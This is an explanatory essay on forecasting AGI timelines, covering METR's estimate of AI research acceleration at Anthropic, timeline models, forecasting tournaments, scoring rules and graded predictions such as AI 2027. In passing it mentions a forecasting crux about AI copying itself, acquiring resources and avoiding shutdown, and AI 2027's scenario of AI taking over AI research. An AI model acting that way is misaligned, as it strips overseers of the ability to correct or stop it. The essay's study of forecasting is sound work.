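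The doubling is a rough estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The old pace is an average over only 19 months, from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders also can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

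Even so, METR had better access than any earlier outside investigator is known to have had, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

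If progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. If each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and computing power still does, research has to contribute three units to raise the total from two to four. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the old rate of research progress.

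Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI assistance doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling output with the same computing power then takes nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, which raises the labour needed further. Cotra puts the required labour speed-up at about 10, as if everyone at Anthropic experienced ten days for each day that passed outside.

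Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, but this is weak confirmation because it relies on self-reports. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited previous research showing that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

The factor of 10 also depends on assuming that labour and computing power matter equally. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives labour a weight of 12% to 35%. At 35%, tripling research output would take 23 times the labour, and at 12% it would take more than 9,000 times, which is not believable. The comparison is rough, because the extra labour in that model comes from additional workers, who get in one another's way, while Cotra imagines the same workers going faster.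 Either labour matters more than the low end of that range allows, or something besides AI labour helped speed Anthropic up.

### How a model turns assumptions into a date

Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, presented one of the first influential timeline models. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using comparisons with biology. The lowest comparison is with the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and the highest is with everything that animals' nervous systems computed over the course of evolution, about 17 orders of magnitude more. The report then projects the price of computing, companies' willingness to spend and the improvement of algorithms to estimate when the largest affordable training run would be big enough. Its median estimate was around 2050.

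Cotra's projections of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. The report's big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. A thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at the first rate and just over six at the second. The 30% figure came mainly from one paper about progress on a single image-recognition task.

The AI Futures Model starts from AI's effect on research instead of from the brain. It works roughly as follows.

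1. It tracks "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
2. An S-shaped curve converts effective compute into the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and hence into a speed-up for human programmers.
3. When AI can do the full range of coding tasks well enough, the model has reached the Automated Coder.
4. The extra labour makes research faster, which raises software efficiency and so feeds back into step 1. Research taste has its own curve, and when that rises far enough the model reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher.
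5. The forecasters run the model many times, drawing each uncertain parameter from a range, and count how many runs reach each milestone by each date.

The forecasters then adjust the result using their own judgement. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Eli Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, because a similar adjustment to an earlier model had turned out well.

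The group's simpler coding forecast, which extends the trend in the speed-up minus one, has only three parameters, so anyone can work through it by hand. Kokotajlo's August estimates were a twofold speed-up today, a doubling time of five months and a 20-fold speed-up for an Automated Coder. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one parameter at a time gives these dates:

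| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up needed is 32-fold | 25 | September 2028 |
| Speed-up today is only 1.2-fold | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |

The doubling time matters most in this version. The threshold hardly matters, because a quantity that doubles every five months soon grows from 20 to 32. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues, although Anthropic's staff surveys implied something closer to three and a half. The 1.2-fold figure is the upper end of the speed-up range of 1.04 to 1.2 that METR measured in a study, though METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

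The original version of the model used time horizons instead, and it was far more sensitive. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the last or a little less. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Then even infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. If every doubling takes five months, only ten fit. METR found that changing this parameter could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Nobody knows the parameter's true value or what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, so two people could agree on every measurement METR has published and still make forecasts 21 years apart.

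That sensitivity was one reason for building the simpler METR model, which has 8 parameters instead of 33. Its main equation is:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency and S′ is how fast it is growing. L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does 90% of the tasks, people can give each remaining task ten times as much attention, so the model divides L by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. As computing power and software improve, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100% but never reaches it.

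The median run automates 99% of AI research in 2032. The date depends most on β and on the efficiency gain needed to go from automating half of research tasks to automating 73% of them, which could be anywhere from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, still gives 2034, and both parameters have to be high to push the date beyond 2036. The note describing the model concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. The first exception limits that conclusion, because much of the sceptics' argument is about whether progress will stall. The parameter values are also educated guesses, and the whole exercise took about 15 hours.

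Agreement between models is evidence only to the extent that the models are independent. The AI Futures Project now sets the Automated Coder threshold in three ways, using time horizons, coding speed-up and company revenue, and in August all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be more confident, but the same few people had guessed the parameters for all three. The AI Futures Project admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that fit their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple speed-up model's results before choosing his own parameters for it.

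These forecasts can also move quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. After METR's report in November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Those runs have a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May makes the date later, because it rules out some of the runs with the fastest growth. Filtering runs is a sensible way to update on new evidence if the model is basically right. But this evidence was very unlikely under the model, so the new forecast comes from a small and unusual set of runs. Simpler extrapolations, which don't use the full model, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

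### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a very different method and reached a very different answer. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they listed ten things that would have to happen, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
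| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
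| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The usual objection is that splitting an event into many stages almost automatically makes it look unlikely. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have a combined chance of 35%, and ten at 80% have 11%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and it has two main sources. First, people find it hard to fully imagine that all the earlier steps have succeeded, so they give later steps probabilities that are too low. For example, if two steps each have a 50% chance but both depend entirely on whether AI can do good research, the chance of both is 50%, but someone who misses the connection and multiplies gets 25%. Second, the list of stages may leave out other routes to the same result.

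Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection and conceded that any framework with ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They replied that their steps were generic enough to cover many routes and that their estimates were conditional probabilities. For instance, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does. Conditioning also lowered some of their estimates, because governments and rival powers would have more reason to interfere if AGI seemed near.

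The reply's method is fair, but some of the inputs look poor after 2026. The 16% for running costs rests partly on doubt that AI would rapidly accelerate hardware progress. METR's evidence is mostly about software, but better software also lowers running costs by reducing the computation needed for the same work. Yet even someone who is certain of the first three steps gets only about 10% from the remaining seven, and that person could agree with the AI Futures Project about everything that happens inside a laboratory. The 2023 paper requires robots and deployment at scale, and it lowers its estimate to account for wars and regulation, while the AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They plainly contradict each other on the first two steps, because a 24% chance by 2043 of suitable algorithms that can learn fast enough is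 very hard to reconcile with a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

### The tournament that changed few minds

If experts disagree because they haven't heard one another's best arguments, having them argue should reduce the disagreement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested this in 2022, on both catastrophic risk and AI progress. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues described the tournament in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), a report for the Forecasting Research Institute. There were 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general.

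The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers mixed the teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's forecasts and reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

After months of this, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Neither group had moved far towards the other, which the organisers called puzzling.

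These figures are estimates of p(doom), not timelines. The median superforecaster thought it roughly 75% likely that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2100, but only about 20% likely by 2050. The tournament ended just before ChatGPT came out, and both groups underestimated AI's later progress on several tests. The tournament therefore shows how little argument alone changed people's views in 2022, but not how they would respond to the evidence available now.

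### How much one crux can settle

Another approach is to look for a crux, wait for it to be resolved and see whether the forecasts converge. An invented example shows how much to expect from this. Two forecasters are estimating the chance of AGI by 2035. Let Q be the claim that AI will at least triple the pace of AI research by the end of 2027.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Q is true | 60% | 20% |
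| Chance of AGI if Q is true | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of AGI if Q is false | 20% | 5% |
| Overall chance of AGI | 50% | 10% |

A's total is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and B's is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1, so they are 40 points apart. If Q turns out to be true, A rises to 70% and B to 30%, and the gap stays at 40 points. If Q turns out to be false, A falls to 20% and B to 5%, and the gap shrinks to 15 points.

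Q is a crux for both A and B, since its answer would change both their forecasts a lot. But one of the two possible answers would bring them no closer together, because they also disagree about what Q would mean for AGI. If B adopted A's 60% for Q and changed nothing else, B's AGI forecast would rise only from 10% to 20%. Before the answer is known, A should expect a gap of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30 points afterwards and B should expect 20, so even a very good crux may leave half or more of the disagreement in place.

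In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them for weeks and proposed questions that might change their minds.

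At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The best crux that would be resolved by 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, or roughly one percentage point.

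The researchers could rule out some simple explanations. The two groups could describe each other's arguments well, and their forecasts for the next few years were not very different. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of AI leading to some very bad outcome within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. That question covered more kinds of bad outcome than the one about bad outcomes by 2100, but the answers suggest that much of the dispute was over how quickly things could go wrong. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and wanted strong evidence before forecasting anything without precedent.

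### Philosophies of history

That finding fits the argument in *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), that the debate over whether AGI will transform society depends more on beliefs about history and technological change than on technical facts. They write that the two camps, which they call "transformationalists" and "skeptics", differ on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what period it makes sense to predict technology, and what path technological progress takes.

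Their history of the transformationalists is much of what makes the argument persuasive. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams generalised the rapid doubling of coal extraction into a law of acceleration and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that a technological singularity was certain, even though nobody could yet predict the process that would produce it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology levels off, but thinks that a faster-improving one always replaces it, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. Because no single stalled technology could refute that belief, it is closer to a philosophy than to a forecast.

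Today's forecasters don't seem to disagree on the first of Fisher and Severini's questions. Both sides of the adversarial collaboration put the probability of powerful AI this century at about 90%, so hardly any of them can have thought that intelligence needs a living brain. They did disagree on the second question, since their views were much closer over a thousand years than over 77.

On the third, technical evidence has clearly mattered. Cotra shortened her timeline after a benchmark result, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates after METR's report, so the disagreement is not purely philosophical. But the report gives a rate of progress over a single year, and people still have to judge what comes next. Someone who thinks in terms of exponential growth expects the speed-up to compound, while someone who has seen many technologies level off expects it to fade as the easy gains run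 out.

New evidence may soon help with that too. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up produces the next, implies superintelligence within a year. If METR measures Anthropic again in late 2027 and finds it still moving at about twice its old pace, the people who expected speed-ups to compound will have been wrong about something important, whereas the sceptics will have been wrong if it is moving at five or ten times its old pace.

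## Checking forecasters' records

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes. But many AGI forecasters have also predicted test scores, revenues and mathematical breakthroughs, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened.

### Scoring a probability

Calibration is the best-known test of a forecaster, but people can pass it without knowing much. Suppose three of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave every event a 30% chance would be perfectly calibrated. One who gave 90% to the three that happened and 10% to the other seven would be a little underconfident, but their forecasts would be far more useful.

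The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Averaged over the ten events, the score is 0.21 for the person who always said 30% and 0.01 for the other.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

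| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 | 2.66 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 93% | 0.005 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 2.66 |

Under both rules, forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. If someone believes an event has probability q and reports p, their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. A person who believes 30% but says 10% to sound sober should expect a score of 0.25 instead of 0.21.

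The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If an unlikely event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance instead of 7% gets a Brier penalty only 0.12 higher, but a logarithmic penalty almost 2 higher. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, so one such answer can ruin a long record.

In his worst miss, Benjamin Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd's Brier penalty is 0.93², or 0.86, while an uninformed guess of 50% would have received 0.25.

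About one in fourteen of the events that a well-calibrated person calls 7% likely should happen, and this may have been one of them. That one result doesn't make always saying 50% a better policy. Over many questions of this kind, always saying 7% scores better unless more than about 28% of the events happen. Even quite different forecasters are hard to tell apart without many questions. If the true chance is 7% each time, someone who says 7% needs about 60 independent questions to get ahead of someone who says 20% by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

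Real tournaments have the same problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, but two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. Luck also affects the rankings in a separate Metaculus competition with about fifty questions a season. Only two of the ten best human forecasters in the spring were in the top ten partway through the summer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

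### Eighteen months of forecasts

In Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts, superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
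| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers in the ESPAI of December 2024: median about 2054 | September 2026 |
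| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects yet |

The ESPAI miss is the most striking, at 28 years, but a median alone can't be scored. A researcher whose median was 2054 might have given the event a 15% or a 0.1% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and those forecasts would score very differently. Still, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences answered the survey, and their typical answer was nearly three decades too late.

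As the last row shows, most forecasters expected the economy to carry on much as usual, and it did. This result is easy to overlook because so little changed, but anyone who had inferred from the mathematics results that mass unemployment was close would have been wrong so far.

Todd judges that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but his rule of thumb allows for a larger error. He writes that readers would have done well to assume that whatever a leader promised in six months would take six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. Applying the same correction to Hassabis's "within three years" would give a date between 2029 and 2035, though nobody knows whether a correction that worked over months also works over years.

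Todd also explains his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, and his forecasts were often halfway between the two. He also misread test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, so a small gain on a hard test can come shortly before a large one.

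A different group did better on similar questions. Epoch AI analysed forecasts about the end of 2025 made by 421 people, many of whom followed the website AI Digest. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They forecast 88% on one software test, where the result was 81%, and 62% on a cybersecurity test, where it was 82%. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

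Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 forecasters. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported forecasting somewhat too high on the benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The conventional view is that forecasters make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating usefulness.

Some LEAP forecasts failed almost at once. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The five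 years of progress that experts expected therefore amounted to a handful of problems, so the miss is less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

The XPT participants made their forecasts in 2022, so there has been more time to check them. By September 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions, which covered energy, weapons and other subjects as well as AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

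| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did clearly better on these four questions, but still not well. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts scored about the same. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual was less accurate than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

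The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median expert thought machines would be removing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, sixty times the actual amount. So a general habit of expecting too little from technology can't explain why the participants underestimated AI.

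### How the choice of questions decides the verdict

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) is a website that grades well-known public predictions and uses AI models to check its verdicts. As of 4 September 2026, it had settled five of eleven predictions, with one hit and four misses. The hit was that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, on which Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet against Paul Christiano. The misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. Someone could use this record to argue that AI forecasts are hype.

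The Ledger's one hit in five and Todd's finding that almost everyone expected too little can both be true, because they cover different predictions. The Ledger's editors pick the claims that got the most attention, and claims usually get attention by being extreme. Todd mostly used numerical forecasts from surveys, which tend to be more moderate. The Ledger's failed predictions are also mainly about AI's effects on jobs and workplaces, while the biggest surprises in Todd's list are in test results, mathematics and revenue.

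Most of the failures on a new list of predictions will also be predictions of fast progress for the first few years, whoever turns out to be right about AGI, because those predictions have earlier deadlines. If someone predicts that something will happen by 2025 and it doesn't, the prediction fails as soon as the year ends. But the prediction that human-level AI is a decade away, which the Ledger attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, can't fail until the decade is over or human-level AI arrives early.

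Grading forecasts also takes judgement. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that within five years "deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", and that people should stop training as radiologists. The Ledger graded him on whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. It plainly had not, since the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But a machine can read scans better than a radiologist without replacing one, so the headcount is more direct evidence against Hinton's career advice than against his claim about ability.

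A hit rate also leaves out how hard the questions were and how confident the forecasters felt. Someone who predicts every day that the sun will rise gets 100%. Yudkowsky's bet shows only that he thought Olympiad gold was more likely than Christiano did. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 of its own 69 predictions, or 48%, as full hits. That is more than double the Ledger's rate, but the report chose the questions and graded the results itself, so the comparison is very weak evidence of who forecasts better.

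When AI progresses quickly, forecasters who tend to predict fast progress look more skilled than they are. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give an 80% chance that AI will beat each of ten benchmark targets, without looking at the benchmarks. If progress is fast and AI beats all ten, the forecaster gets an excellent Brier score of 0.04. If progress is slow and AI beats none, the score is 0.64. A colleague who said 50% for each target would get 0.25 in both cases. The ten questions mostly test a single guess about the pace of progress.

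AI progressed quickly during the period Todd assessed, and even a few months' difference in timing can change the impression. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of early research automation because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that its author had thought quite possible. The sceptics would have looked better in a scorecard drawn up that autumn than they did in Todd's a year later. But several separately recruited groups of forecasters also underestimated AI between 2022 and 2025, so a single lucky stretch is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

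### The score of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because its authors put dates and numbers into the story. Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the main points, such as timelines and government involvement, but had to fill in many specifics that it knew were individually unlikely, including the AI's goals.

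AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores how fast each quantity moved as a percentage of its pace in the scenario, so 50% means half as fast. In February 2026 the overall score was about 65%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The best result on a software test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, far short of the predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

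The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. The authors averaged over categories such as computing power and revenue, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and those had held up well. The authors preferred the lower figures because they care less about computing power than about what AI can do with it.

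One category was ambiguous even before the results were combined. The length of coding tasks that AI can do grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. Another category changed because the authors now think AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so the story started from too high a point. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of them acknowledged being unsure how best to handle this in the calculation.

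In a note added in July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall score to about 75%, and by August the group's range was 70–90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by an amount that the scenario didn't reach until five months later. This is one important indicator, but it doesn't mean that everything in the scenario is happening five months early.

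The scenario did worse on politics. The AI Futures Project considers the mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government consolidates its AI companies into a national effort, more of a miss. It thinks the leading companies' security is weaker than in the story, and says its biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey it had chosen. The scenario also put one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the project found a gap of zero to two months.

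This is a good record on technology and money for a story that many readers took for science fiction in 2025. The forecasters graded it themselves, but they published their predictions beforehand and put the calculations in a public spreadsheet. The part that made *AI 2027* famous, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent, is still almost entirely in the future.

### Moving the date both ways

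In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for dangerous AI. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The group's own account, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objects that such reports compared the year previously considered most likely with a new median, and that some mistook the results of a model run using Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view.

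These are the medians for AGI that the group lists:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

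The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 is a guess based on a 30% forecast for 2040, and the 2030 figure from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which isn't quite the same as AGI. Between *AI 2027*'s publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved two to three years later and Lifland's about four. These shifts were real, but smaller than the jump from 2027 to the early 2030s that newspapers reported.

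In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its AGI medians earlier again, by about a year and a half. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in METR's measurements, and one of them, Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one. By November all the forecasters gave at least a 35% chance of AGI before 2028. Part of the change since January may come from a decision in August to forecast only what would happen without a deliberate slowdown.

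Forecasters ought to change their forecasts when evidence arrives, even if critics could read the changes as indecision, and revisions in both directions are a healthier sign than revisions in one. If people can predict that their next revision will be towards an earlier date, they should already have moved. Kokotajlo seems to have kept underreacting during his long run of revisions from 2070 to 2027. The swings of 2025 and 2026 don't have that pattern, but they are large. In ten months, Lifland went from even odds by January 2035 to at least 35% before 2028, so anybody who had planned around the first forecast would have had to start again.

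### "Always 15 to 25 years away"

People often dismiss all forecast dates for AGI by saying that experts have always put it 15 to 25 years away. There is some historical basis for this. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

The complaint is wrong about the surveys. The ESPAI medians put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Only the latest falls in the range, and the distance shrank by more years than passed between surveys. The complaint fits Kokotajlo's median better over a short period, since that median put AGI about four and a half years away in December 2022 and about five years away in January 2026.

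Forecasters could keep predicting that AGI is 20 years away without fooling themselves. If AGI had the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would put the median 20 years ahead each time someone asked, until the year it arrived. Past failures are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't tell us what the right date is. The famous failures are also a biased sample, because people remember bold predictions that failed better than cautious ones that nobody wrote down.

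### From next year's test to the date of AGI

The two direct tests so far give little support for trusting the AGI forecasts of whoever best predicted 2025 and 2026. In the XPT data, accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term catastrophic risks, though this concerns p(doom) more than timelines. In Epoch AI's analysis of the 421 forecasters, which does deal with timelines, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted 2025 about equally well, with a small difference in favour of the later group.

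Short-term scores are so uninformative partly because the questions aren't independent. One strong model can raise the results on a dozen tests in the same week. Statisticians can estimate how many independent questions a set is equivalent to with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of questions and ρ is the average correlation between the forecaster's errors on them. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to less than two.

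Conditions also change. Forecasters who followed the trend in 2025 were right because the faster trend since 2024 continued. The date of AGI depends on things that recent forecasters have barely had to predict, such as what happens when AI does most of the research, whether investors keep paying for computing power, and whether governments step in.

Forecasting benchmarks is also different from forecasting AGI. Epoch AI points out that people can expect rapid gains on tests and still forecast a late date for AGI because they doubt that the tests measure what matters. Erdil and Lifland differ in this way. If AI does well on the tests, both will have forecast the results correctly, but those results won't resolve their disagreement about AGI.

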